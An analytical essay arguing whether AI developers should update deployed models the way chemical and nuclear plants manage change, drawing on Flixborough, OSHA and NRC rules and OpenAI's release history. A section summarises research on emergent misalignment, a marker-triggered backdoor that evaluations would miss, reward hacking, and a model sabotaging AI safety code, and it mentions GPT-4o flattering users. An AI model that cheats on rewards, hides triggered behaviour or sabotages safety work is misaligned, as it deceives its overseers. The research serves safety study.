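# Industrial change control as a model for updating deployed frontier AI

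## How plants control change and how AI models are updated

Plants that handle dangerous materials, or supply power and water, use industrial change control to decide whether and how to modify a system that is already running. Its central practice is management of change, a written procedure for reviewing, authorising and recording a modification before making it. Engineers keep a baseline, the recorded and approved state of the system, so that they can detect any departure from it. Before making a change, they carry out a hazard review, a structured search for ways the change could cause harm. They often introduce the change in stages. The plant operator makes the decision. "Plant operator" here means the organisation that runs the plant and is responsible for its safety, not its control-room staff.

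Developers, the companies that train frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day), also change systems that people are using. They usually serve the models as well as train them. A deployer builds a product or work process on a developer's model, and a user uses the model directly or through a deployer's product. When a developer changes the model, the change reaches deployers and users, mostly without any decision on their part. Whether developers should adopt the plants' practices depends first on what those practices are and why the plants adopted them.

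### Why a plant prefers a known state

Plants run on operational technology (OT): computers and software that monitor or control physical processes such as refineries, power grids and waterworks. NIST, the US standards institute, compared OT with office information technology (IT) in a security guide of September 2023. An office can reboot a faulty machine, and a fault usually just delays business. In a plant, a reboot may be unacceptable because the process cannot run without its controller, and a fault can kill people or poison a river. IT departments apply software updates promptly and often automatically. With OT, the vendor tests an update and the plant tests it again. The plant then plans the outage days or weeks ahead and deploys the update incrementally. OT equipment also stays in use much longer, typically 10 to 15 years compared with three to five in an office.

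The caution has a reason beyond the size of the possible accident. Much of what protects a plant is knowledge about one particular configuration. Its engineers have worked out safe temperatures and pressures for the equipment they have, set the alarms to match, written procedures around those limits and trained the staff on the procedures. A new component can upset some of this while being better in every respect that its buyer thought about. OSHA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety in the United States, gives the example of a maintenance department that swaps a steel valve for a brass one. It wants the plant to work out whether the operating procedures must change too. (Ammonia, for one, attacks brass.)

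Making a change can also be dangerous in itself. In 1990 OSHA proposed that employers correct deficient equipment before using it again. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the notice that introduced the final rule, quotes the oil company Amoco's objection that "shutdowns and startups are inherently dangerous operations". OSHA revised the requirement, and an employer may now correct the fault "in a safe and timely manner" if it keeps the operation safe in the meantime.

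Even so, the known state can become unsafe over time. NIST counts unpatched software among the greatest vulnerabilities a system can have, and many plants run operating systems that vendors no longer patch.

### Management of change in US law

OSHA wrote its rule after several chemical disasters. A release of methyl isocyanate at Bhopal in India killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, and an accident at a Phillips 66 chemical plant in Texas killed 24 in October 1989. The rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, took effect in May 1992 as section 1910.119 of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It applies to processes that involve a listed chemical above a threshold quantity, or 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid, with exceptions such as retail facilities and oil drilling. The law firm Orr & Reno lists the rule's revision among OSHA's long-term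 actions for 2026, which means OSHA expects to take no new regulatory step on it within twelve months.

Paragraph (l) of the rule, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), covers management of change. OSHA called this one of the most important parts of a safety programme because many of the incidents it had reviewed "resulted from some type of change to the process". It gave the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, England, as an example.

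The employer must have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and to facilities that affect a covered process. The only exemption is for a replacement in kind, meaning one that satisfies the existing design specification. The rule also covers software. In its non-binding guidance, OSHA lists computer program revisions among the changes to manage, along with changes to alarms and interlocks (devices that automatically block an unsafe operation).

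The procedures must ensure that someone has addressed five matters before any change. Suppose a plant wants to run a reactor above its written temperature limit to improve yield.

1. The technical basis for the change. The engineers explain why the higher temperature should raise the yield and what calculation or trial supports them.
2. The impact on safety and health. They work out what the heat does to the pressure, whether the relief valve can still cope, and who would be standing nearby if it could not.
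3. Modifications to operating procedures. The control-room staff need new limits, and new instructions for the moment when the temperature passes them.
4. The time period. The change may be permanent, or it may be a two-week trial. OSHA's guidance is blunt about the second kind: temporary changes "have caused a number of catastrophes over the years", and without a time limit that somebody monitors they tend to become permanent. When the trial ends, the procedure must also make sure that the reactor goes back to its original condition.
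5. Authorisation. The plant settles in advance who may approve such a change.

The plant would have needed none of this if it had only wanted to adjust the temperature within the written limits. OSHA wants staff to be free to do that, but they need a review when they propose to go outside the limits.

The rule sets no maximum temperature, doesn't specify who must approve a change, and requires no approval from outside the plant. OSHA deliberately prescribed the questions and left the answers to the people who know the process, because it had concluded from an earlier inspection programme that detailed specifications "tend to freeze technology" and could even reduce employers' efforts at safety. An AI developer could therefore ask all five questions about a change to a language model now, whereas it would have no use for a rule that specified pipe diameters.

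Two duties follow the decision. First, before the process restarts, the employer must inform and train everyone whose job the change affects, including maintenance workers and contractors. Some companies had read the draft as covering only the employees who operate the process. OSHA answered that a maintenance or contract worker who does not know of a change may cause an incident by doing the job the old way. This can happen even when the new equipment has no defect.

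The employer's other duty is to update the plant's safety information (its safe limits, piping diagrams, relief-system design, interlocks) and operating procedures if the change alters them. The next person to review a change starts from these documents, and so does the team that must revisit the analysis of the whole process's hazards at least every five years. If the employer skipped these updates a few times, reviewers would be assessing changes using documents that no longer matched the plant.

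A modification large enough to change the safety information also needs a pre-startup safety review under paragraph (i) of the same rule. Before any highly hazardous chemical enters the process, the employer must confirm that construction and equipment match the design, that adequate safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place, that the modification meets the requirements of paragraph (l), and that every employee who operates the process has completed training. For a new facility, the employer must also have done a full hazard analysis, such as a HAZOP, and dealt with its recommendations. In the pre-startup review, the employer checks what was actually built, which may differ from the plan examined in the management-of-change review.

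### The parts of a deployed AI system

A person who types a question into a chatbot is dealing with more than a model. The deployed system is everything that shapes the model's output:

- the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned;
- the numerical precision at which the servers store those weights and calculate with them (lower precision is cheaper and can alter the answers);
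- the system prompt, standing instructions that the developer or deployer places ahead of the user's words;
- classifiers, usually smaller models that screen requests and answers for forbidden content;
- routing, the rules that decide which of several models handles a request;
- retrieval, which fetches documents for the model to draw on, and tools, such as web search, that the model can operate.

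An update is any change to any part of the deployed system. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort these changes into three layers. Changes to weights and precision belong to the model layer. Most other changes, such as those to the amount of computation the developer allows for each answer, belong to the system layer. The surface layer covers differences between the chatbot and the API (the interface through which deployers' software calls the model) and the substitution of one model for another mid-session. Abraham and Bucknall point out that governance frameworks focus mainly on the model layer, although many changes happen in the system layer.

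OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a public log, record several kinds of update. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, under a heading that describes the change as a system prompt update. In October 2025 it retrained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress, and at the same time began sending it some sensitive conversations that had been going to slower reasoning models.

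In a third case, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question at two settings, Standard and Light, on 10 January 2026. It did so because users seemed to prefer faster answers. The update also unintentionally shortened the time at a third setting, Extended, which people choose when they want the model to take longer. OpenAI restored that setting on 4 February, 25 days later. The log contains no report of harm, and there may have been none. The case would still interest a plant engineer, because an adjustment that does not look like it needs a review affected another part of the system.

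Deployers can partly protect themselves by choosing which model name their software calls. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". An alias is a stable name that the developer can point to a different snapshot. "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" is evidently an alias. API customers could use it to reach a revised GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*. A silent update materially affects behaviour without the developer publicly disclosing it, so a change to a classifier can be a silent update even if the weights do not change.

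### How an update reaches users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest first-hand description of how AI models are ordinarily updated. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing an April 2025 update that had made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, flatter its users. The description covers one company at one time, and it includes promises to improve.

The process begins with post-training. The developer takes a base model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals might measure whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by users, and their relative weight shapes the model's behaviour. OpenAI's teams often test many small adjustments separately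 and then combine them into one candidate.

OpenAI next evaluates the candidate model. Automated tests measure its mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. Experienced staff also talk to it at length, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations can stop a launch, but in the spring of 2025 they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. If a model might be at the frontier, the company also tests it for severe dangers, such as help with bioweapons, and has people attack it to find weaknesses.

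If the candidate passes, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of everyone else. If the results look good, OpenAI releases the new version. A plant must finish its pre-startup review before any hazardous chemical enters the process, whereas an A/B test exposes real users to the candidate before the developer has decided whether to release it.

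The most formal gate on this route guards against extreme outcomes. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards and does not deploy a model whose risk exceeds acceptable levels. It records why it accepts the remaining risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail, and it keeps monitoring after release. These steps would be familiar to a process-safety engineer. But they apply to risks of severe harm, which for OpenAI include a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. A change that made a chatbot slightly worse at disagreeing with people would probably fall below that threshold.

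Not every update goes through the full process. OpenAI describes its changes to thinking time as periodic adjustments that draw on "ongoing experiments", and doesn't mention expert testing or safety evaluation there.

### New models and updates to models in service

The release log includes both updates to models in service and releases of new models. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant, which kept its name and its place in ChatGPT and the API. This is the closer match to a modification at a running plant, because people had already built habits and products on the model when its behavior changed. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI introduced a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A new model released alongside the old one is more like a new unit at the plant. It brings its own hazards, perhaps larger ones, but nobody depends on it yet.

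Launching a model under a new name can also update a system already in service. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May 2026, it wrote that it was "updating ChatGPT's default model". That description is accurate for someone who never looks at ChatGPT's model menu. Retiring a model has a similar effect. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on their successors. A launch therefore counts as an update wherever the new model takes over the old one's work without the user or deployer choosing it. Where the old model remains available and people can switch when they like, the launch is an addition, and the case for plant-style change control is weaker.

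### The argument in four premises

The proposal that developers should update deployed models as plants modify running processes rests on an argument with four premises.

1. Reviewing changes prevents plant accidents.
2. AI updates carry the same kind of danger, because a change judged small can have unforeseen effects on people who rely on the system.
3. The mechanism by which each plant practice works also exists for AI.
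4. The benefit exceeds the cost of slower updates.

The first premise needs testing, even though it sounds obvious. Many accidents followed a change, but that does not show that a review would have stopped them. OSHA's *Process Safety Management Rulemaking*, the agency's short history of the rule, credits the rule with improving safety but acknowledges that major incidents have continued. If plants gained only paperwork from change control, AI developers have nothing to borrow from it. The section "Whether change control prevents accidents in plants" reviews the evidence.

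The second premise is that AI updates resemble plant changes in kind, though no chatbot update compares with Bhopal in scale. In both cases, someone may judge a change to be minor while people who have adapted to the old behaviour carry on as before. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the February 2026 revision of GPT-5.2 Instant as "not a huge change", The Decoder reported, and nothing suggests that he was wrong. But the developer makes that judgement before most of the effects are visible, and the update can affect an enormous number of people. OpenAI said in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people use its Instant model every day, so small improvements make a big difference. Small mistakes would also make a big difference, and after the GPT-4o episode OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". "Which AI updates need review and who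 approves them" tests this premise by asking whether anyone can tell a harmless update from a risky one in advance, and "Staged rollout and rollback" covers the GPT-4o case, which is the best-documented evidence.

The third premise has to be judged separately for each practice, because each works in its own way and a developer could sensibly adopt one and reject another. Freezing a configuration helps only if the configuration really stays the same. A staged introduction helps only if the harm shows up early, in a small group, and somebody is measuring it. A plant operator's power to refuse a change protects people only if the operator understands the change and has the means to refuse it. A hazard review depends on reviewers who can imagine how the system might fail. These practices are covered in "Frozen configurations and fixed model versions", "Staged rollout and rollback", "Consent of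 those who depend on the model" and "Hazard review before an update".

"The cost of waiting" tests the fourth premise. An AI update may repair a dangerous fault, which then remains in the deployed model until the review ends. The premise could easily hold for a personality change but fail for an urgent security fix, and the conclusion would then have to distinguish between them. "What frontier developers should and should not take from plants" draws that conclusion.

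## Whether change control prevents accidents in plants

The 1974 Flixborough explosion is a good test of the first premise because a change caused it and investigators reconstructed that change in detail. The official account is *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the report of a Court of Inquiry that sat for 70 days and heard 173 witnesses.

### The Flixborough bypass

Nypro's works at Flixborough made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. One section of the plant oxidised cyclohexane, a liquid comparable to petrol, in a chain of six reactors at 155°C and a pressure of 8.8 kg/cm², about four times that in a car tyre. Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before it, so the liquid ran down the chain by gravity. Short pipes with expansion bellows (flexible sections that absorb movement) joined the reactors.

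On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor. The next morning the plant manager found a crack about six feet long. At a meeting that day, those present decided to remove the reactor, bridge the gap with a pipe and restart the plant with the other five. Only the area engineer was seriously concerned about restarting before anyone knew why the reactor had cracked or whether the others were cracking too. The rest of the discussion was about getting back into production quickly. Nobody saw the bridge as more than "a routine plumbing job", and nobody at the meeting noticed that its ends would be at different heights.

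The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Staff calculated that a 20-inch pipe could carry the flow and that a straight one could hold the working pressure. But the pipe they built had two bends, to allow for the difference in height, and a bellows at each end. Under pressure, an assembly of this shape tends to turn, which forces the bellows sideways, and bellows cannot safely take a sideways load. The thrust on them was about 38 tonnes.

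Nobody calculated any of this or consulted the British Standard or the bellows manufacturer's guide, which clearly warned against using two bellows out of line without adequate support for the pipe. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The area engineer sketched proper supports but did not insist on them, and nobody installed them. The pipe rested instead on scaffold poles meant to hold it during assembly.

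Staff then tested the section for leaks with nitrogen at pressures up to 9 kg/cm². The safety valves were set to open at 11 kg/cm². According to The Chemical Engineer (2024), calculations showed that the bellows would very probably fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar, slightly below the valve setting. The British Standard called for a strength test above the valve setting. The inquiry concluded that such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and averted the disaster.

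The bypass held for two months. On 1 June, during another start-up, it tore apart and released a cloud of cyclohexane, which exploded with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaged 1,821 houses. It happened on a Saturday, when far fewer people than usual were at work. Engineers later disputed what triggered the rupture. Process Engineering's *FLIXBOROUGH 25 years on* proposes a "water theory" in place of the inquiry's explanation, but that theory also starts from a bent pipe between two poorly restrained bellows.

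### What a later procedure would have caught

OSHA's five questions and its pre-startup review became law 18 years after the explosion. The table matches them to what Nypro left undone.

| What happened at Flixborough | Later step | What the step should have turned up |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody established why the reactor had cracked or inspected the other five | Technical basis | Nypro had no grounds for believing that the other reactors were sound |
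| Nobody calculated the forces on a bent pipe or read the manufacturer's guide | Impact on safety and health | The bellows could not take the load |
| At least one technician let the pressure run slightly above normal during start-up, which was harmless in the original plant | Operating procedures | The bypass had removed the safety margin behind this habit |
| The post of works engineer was vacant | Authorisation | Nobody on site was qualified to approve the design |
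| Nobody installed the supports or tested the assembly's strength | Pre-startup review | The supports were missing, and a proper test would have burst the pipe |

The right-hand column holds only if somebody competent would have answered the questions, which is doubtful for most of them. The stand-in for the works engineer had an electrical background, and the senior managers were chemical engineers. If asked about the impact on safety, they might have written "none". Nypro did have an outside engineer on call, a Mr Hughes of the National Coal Board, who told the inquiry that he would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors and finding the cause of the crack before any restart. A rule about who may authorise a change might have forced somebody to telephone him. The inquiry believed that a delay of several days would have revealed at least some of the problems, but added that "we cannot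 be certain".

Deciding whether a change needs review takes much less expertise than the review itself. Nypro's managers skipped the engineering because the job looked routine. OSHA's rule would have required a review however the job looked, because a bent pipe is not a replacement in kind for a reactor.

An earlier change would have been harder to catch. Staff had sprayed cooling water on the reactor to dilute a small leak, and nitrates in the water cracked the steel. Mundy (2024), in *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster*, asks whether even a formal review would have spotted the danger. The review might have needed both a chemist who knew what was in the water and an engineer who knew what nitrates do to steel.

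### A software update at the Hatch nuclear plant

A software change can be much less conspicuous than the removal of a reactor. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) describes how a software update led to a 48-hour reactor shutdown at the Hatch plant in Georgia. On 7 March 2008, a Southern Company engineer updated a computer on the plant's business network that monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's control systems. The update was supposed to keep the data on the two systems synchronised. When the computer rebooted, it reset the data on the control system. According to Krebs, the safety systems wrongly registered the missing data as a drop in cooling water and shut the reactor down.

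The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) contradicts the last part of this story. According to the report, Unit 2 was at full power when it lost its feedwater, which replaces the water a reactor boils off. The water level fell to about 90 inches above the top of the fuel before backup systems restored it. The safety systems therefore seem to have responded to a real drop.

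The plant reported the event within hours, while the cause was still under investigation, so the notice does not mention software. The two accounts would be consistent if the reset had interrupted the feedwater, but that is an inference. The main evidence linking the event to the update is Krebs's report, which quotes a company spokeswoman, Carrie Phillips. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, gives a similar account but may have drawn on the same reporting.

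Phillips said company technicians knew that some computers on the business and control networks communicated in both directions. They had found this while looking for security weaknesses but had not yet corrected it. The engineer who installed the update did not know that a reboot on one network would force a reset on the other. A review that brought the technicians and the engineer together beforehand could well have prevented the shutdown, but only if someone had recognized that an update to a monitoring computer on the business network needed review. Afterwards the plant's engineers physically removed the network connections between the affected servers, which protects the control system even if nobody reviews the next update.

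### The Chemical Safety Board's cases

The US Chemical Safety Board investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies. Its August 2001 bulletin, *Management of Change*, describes two accidents from 1998, six years after OSHA's rule took effect. In both, staff were improvising a way to clear a vessel.

At the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, a storm cut the power and left a tall drum partly filled with hot, tarry oil. When a similar drum was opened in 1996, water, oil and coke had poured out, and an internal team had recommended written procedures, but the refinery never completed them. After the storm, staff let the drum stand. Sensors on its outer wall read about 230°F, compared with 800°F for a typical full drum, so staff judged it safe to open. But the tar had insulated its own core, and when the drum was opened, hot vapour escaped and caught fire, killing six people.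 A heat-transfer calculation would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool, but no engineer attended the meeting that decided to open it.

At the CONDEA Vista chemical plant in Baltimore, sludge blocked a reactor about three months after the company changed how it made its catalyst. A chemist tested a sample and found that it gave off heat and gas in water. An engineer calculated how much heat the water could absorb, and together they recommended flushing the reactor with water. They went home after the temperature seemed to settle, but the reading came from a sensor in a stagnant pipe. A supervisor then left the night shift a one-line instruction to use steam. He meant a short burst, but the night shift injected it continuously and the reactor exploded, injuring four people.

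The Board concluded that both accidents were avoidable and that neither was an emergency requiring a quick decision. It recommended extending management of change to departures from normal operation as well as altered equipment.

The Equilon accident supports the premise that change control prevents accidents. CONDEA Vista fits it less well, because two qualified people examined the plan to add water, using a laboratory test and a calculation, and still recommended something hazardous. The Board said that a formal hazard analysis could have helped and that a technical manager "may have detected" the flaws. This is plausible, but if every failed review is treated as evidence that a better review was needed, no accident could count against the premise.

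### What accident counts cannot show

The evidence beyond individual cases is vague. Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019) reports that ARIA, a database of technological accidents in France and abroad, contains "many examples" of accidents that followed changes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Safety Board To Issue Two Safety Bulletins* (2000) says only that ineffective management of change "likely contributed" to three serious accidents.

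A 2010 study of refineries found that 50 per cent of process safety incidents occurred during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Releases Safety Digest on Startups and Shutdowns* (2018). This figure does not measure how many incidents bad changes caused, because a refinery may start up after routine maintenance with nothing altered, or after a change that it reviewed thoroughly.

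A direct count of accidents after unreviewed changes would be more relevant, but it would lack a comparison group. Suppose that accident files recorded 60 accidents after unreviewed changes and 20 after reviewed ones. Judging whether review helped would also require the total number of changes of each kind. If plants had made 30,000 unreviewed changes and 10,000 reviewed ones, one in 500 changes of each kind would have led to an accident, and review would have made no difference. If they had instead made 10,000 unreviewed changes and 30,000 reviewed ones, an unreviewed change would have been nine times as likely to lead to an accident.

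Counts of the changes that went well are missing, and US law does not require plants to collect all of them. OSHA (2006) explained in an interpretation letter that employers need not keep a log of changes, although it recommends some form of tracking. The management-of-change rule also does not require a file to prove that a replacement was in kind. An unreviewed change may leave no record. Successful reviews are also hard to count, because a bypass that an engineer rejects on paper never becomes an incident.

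Even complete data would need careful interpretation. Plants presumably review their most dangerous changes most thoroughly, which would make reviews look less effective than they are. Plants that review carefully probably also train staff and maintain equipment carefully, which would make reviews look more effective than they are.

### How the procedure fails in practice

*Common Failures in Management of Change* (Clarke, 2019) draws on the author's nearly 25 years as a risk engineer in the insurance industry. Clarke doubts that he sees any element of process safety abused more often than management of change, except possibly permits to work, the written permissions for hazardous jobs. This is one person's impression, though an insurer's engineer sees many plants.

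The simplest abuse of change control is to do the work first and fill in the form afterwards. The file then looks much like one from a real review, but nobody had a chance to stop the change. Mundy, who leads a process safety team at BP, recommends a computerised database that blocks each stage until someone with the right competence has signed. He also wants regular quality audits and reviewers who are independent of the person proposing the change. OSHA already expects employers to audit a representative sample of their reviews.

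Temporary changes cause trouble in two ways. Staff may review them less strictly because they will soon be gone, so the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2004) insists on the same rigour as for permanent changes. Temporary changes may also outlast their time limit, and to address this Mundy proposes tracking due dates and reporting the number of overdue changes to management.

Changes of staff are the hardest to control, because people can leave at any time and some of what they know is difficult to measure. At Flixborough, the vacant post meant that the person most likely to object was absent, and AIChE notes in a case history that the vacancy also shifted work onto the remaining staff. The inquiry recommended special care with decisions that the holder of a vacant post would normally make. Mundy writes that fifty years later the industry still does not manage organisational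 change consistently.

Stricter rules do not solve all of this. Mundy warns that an inefficient process delays safety improvements and tempts people to bypass it. Some plants therefore have a shortened route for emergencies, which "The cost of waiting" discusses.

### How far the evidence supports the premise

The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a review can prevent an accident if it happens before the restart, involves people who understand the hazard and has the power to stop the change. The strongest support comes from Flixborough, where the missing pressure test would have burst the pipe whatever the staff believed about it. Support is weaker for reviews that depend on somebody imagining the fault, as CONDEA Vista shows. The accident record also gives no estimate of how many accidents change control prevents. An AI developer that adopted the forms but not the tests and qualified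 reviewers would have little reason to expect fewer failures.

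## Which AI updates need review and who approves them

Nobody at Flixborough thought the bypass needed an engineering review, and it seems nobody at Hatch thought a change to a monitoring computer needed one either. A change procedure protects a plant only if someone recognises that there is a change to review, so every such procedure starts by sorting changes into those that need review and those that don't. The second premise of the argument, that an update judged small can have unforeseen effects, is a claim about this sorting. If AI developers could reliably tell harmless updates from risky ones in advance, they could review the risky ones and release the rest, and the premise would fail.

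### Replacement in kind

OSHA's rule defines a replacement in kind as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Such a replacement needs no review, so a plant can swap a worn valve for another of the specified material, size and pressure rating, even one from a different manufacturer. Installing a brass valve requires review if the specification calls for steel. A maintenance worker with the data sheet can apply this test in a minute without knowing why the designer chose steel.

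The test only works if there is a design specification. In its 2006 interpretation letter, OSHA explained that safe operation depends partly on the original design and the intent behind it. Anyone proposing a change needs access to both, especially where staff turnover is high, so plants must keep their reviews of changes to chemicals and equipment for the life of the process.

The specification does not have to be the latest one. OSHA gave the example of an ammonia refrigeration system that started up in 1994 under a 1992 standard. The plant can generally keep following that standard after the industry issues a newer one, if it documented what it built and does not change the equipment.

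A specification lists only a few of a part's thousands of properties. This is usually enough, because the listed properties largely determine the others that matter. For example, engineers understand why a steel pipe of known grade and thickness will hold a given pressure even when nobody is testing it. The comparison is difficult for language models because it is unclear whether they have a similar short list of properties that largely determine the rest.

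### What could serve as a specification for a model

One candidate for the specification is the developer's published rules of behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. But every model in service breaks such rules some of the time, so the old version does not fully satisfy them either. Two models could also follow the rules equally well and still feel very different to a user. A reviewer can use the rules to help decide whether a behaviour is a fault, but not to show that nothing has changed.

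An evaluation set comes closer to a data sheet. The developer could require a new version to score within one point of the old one on every test, and could run that check automatically overnight. But the check would miss changes in behavior that the tests don't cover. OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery when it released the GPT-4o update described in "Staged rollout and rollback".

The third candidate is the behaviour of the previous version. This is the specification that matters to deployers, because they built their products around it. A developer can send the same prompts to both versions and compare the answers. However, a model's answers to the same prompt often vary, so it takes many prompts to separate a real change from noise. An update that corrects a fault is also supposed to change the answers, so somebody still has to decide which differences were intended.

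Strictly speaking, only an exact copy qualifies as a replacement in kind: the same weights at the same precision, with the same system prompt and classifiers, moved to another server of the same type. A developer could still build a workable but looser test by using an evaluation set to compare the updated model with the previous version. This test would exempt enough updates from review to be useful, but it would be safe only if the behaviour the developer measures is a good guide to the rest of the model's behaviour.

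### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues showed that it can be a bad guide. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained the finished model a little further, on 6,000 programming examples in which a user asks for help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to grade the answers. About 20 per cent counted as misaligned because they expressed hostility to people or gave harmful advice. Some included the claim that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On a wider set of questions, which the researchers had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent.

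In one control experiment, a model fine-tuned on secure code behaved normally. In another, so did a model fine-tuned on the same insecure code as in the main experiment, but with user requests that gave a legitimate purpose for it, such as a class on computer security. A reviewer who inspected only the code could not have distinguished this harmless dataset from the harmful one.

The researchers also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a marker appeared in the prompt. It gave misaligned answers about 50 per cent of the time with the marker and less than 0.1 per cent of the time without it. An evaluation team that did not know about the marker would almost certainly have passed this model.

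Other groups have found the effect with different data and training methods. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) reports misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI produced it with reinforcement learning, by rewarding wrong answers. They also found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour, so the damage can be easy to repair once somebody notices it.

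These experiments used deliberately bad training data, which no developer would knowingly put into an update. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, is closer to ordinary practice. The researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other settings. When it worked on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. A developer could easily introduce a flawed reward signal by accident, although here the researchers had made the cheating easier to learn.

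This evidence establishes the second premise for retraining, that a change confined to one subject can alter behaviour in subjects nobody thought to test. It doesn't show how often ordinary updates go wrong, and it has little bearing on updates that leave the weights unchanged.

It is also a reason not to sort updates by size. Abraham and Bucknall note that the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI include an indicative computing-power threshold for substantial modifications. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples uses a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train GPT-4o, so such a threshold would miss it.

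### The nuclear rule's eight questions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sorts changes by their effect on a plant's safety analysis. Every licensed reactor has a final safety analysis report, in which the plant operator describes the equipment and procedures, the accidents it has considered, and the calculations showing that the plant would cope with them. Section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs departures from that report. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* contains the version in force in July 2026.

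The first step is to decide whether there is a change at all. A modification counts if it affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. The operator can then go ahead without the NRC's permission, provided that the technical specifications in its licence stay the same and the answer to all eight of these questions is no. Would the change:

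1. make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent?
2. make a malfunction of safety-related equipment more than minimally more likely?
3. make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse?
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse?
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that is not in the report?
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the report?
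7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material?
8. depart from the method of evaluation that the operator used to show that the plant is safe?

If any answer is yes, the operator must get a licence amendment before making the change. If every answer is no, the operator decides for itself, but it must write down its reasons and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. It keeps records of changes to the facility until the licence ends.

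None of the questions concerns how much work a change involves or how routine it looks. The fifth and sixth would suit AI particularly well, because a developer can answer them without estimating risk numerically. If a chatbot that could only produce text gains the ability to send email, new kinds of accident become possible, however rare they are. The eighth also has a clear counterpart in AI. A developer might replace the tests that justified releasing a model and then report that an update passes the new ones. The model may be no less safe, but the old and new results are no longer comparable, so someone independent should review the new tests.

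The first four questions are harder to apply to AI because they compare a change with accidents the operator has already analysed. A reactor is built for one purpose, so its list of possible accidents can be fairly complete. A general-purpose model has no comparably complete list. Its developer may have studied bioweapons and cyberattacks thoroughly but never considered what happens when a lonely user talks to the model every night for a year.

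Under the rule, an operator measures each new change against a safety report that already includes the changes it has evaluated since the report was last updated. This keeps the baseline accurate, but in principle it also lets a series of minimal increases add up without any one of them needing permission. A developer using the rule would inherit this weakness and may update a model many times a year, so it would also need to compare each version with a fixed earlier one.

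In July 2026, the NRC proposed relaxing the rule. The proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let operators answer the first two questions by calculating risks, such as the yearly frequency of damage to the reactor core. The NRC did not allow such calculations when it wrote the present version in 1999 to correct inconsistencies in how operators applied the old criteria. The proposal would also let operators change methods of evaluation without asking for approval, if the NRC had approved their programme for checking that their methods are credible.

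The public had until 31 August to comment on the proposal (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). In late October, gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the same executive order, so the proposal was apparently still pending.

Operators can use numerical risk estimates because they have decades of data on pumps, valves and reactor cores. No AI developer can currently make a credible estimate of how often an update will cause a given harm, so the older, more qualitative version of the rule is the better model for AI.

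### Change plans approved in advance

Asking a regulator about each risky change would be slow for a product that changes every few weeks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) avoids this delay for medical devices that contain AI by letting the manufacturer describe future changes when it first applies to sell the device. The FDA approves this plan together with the product, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

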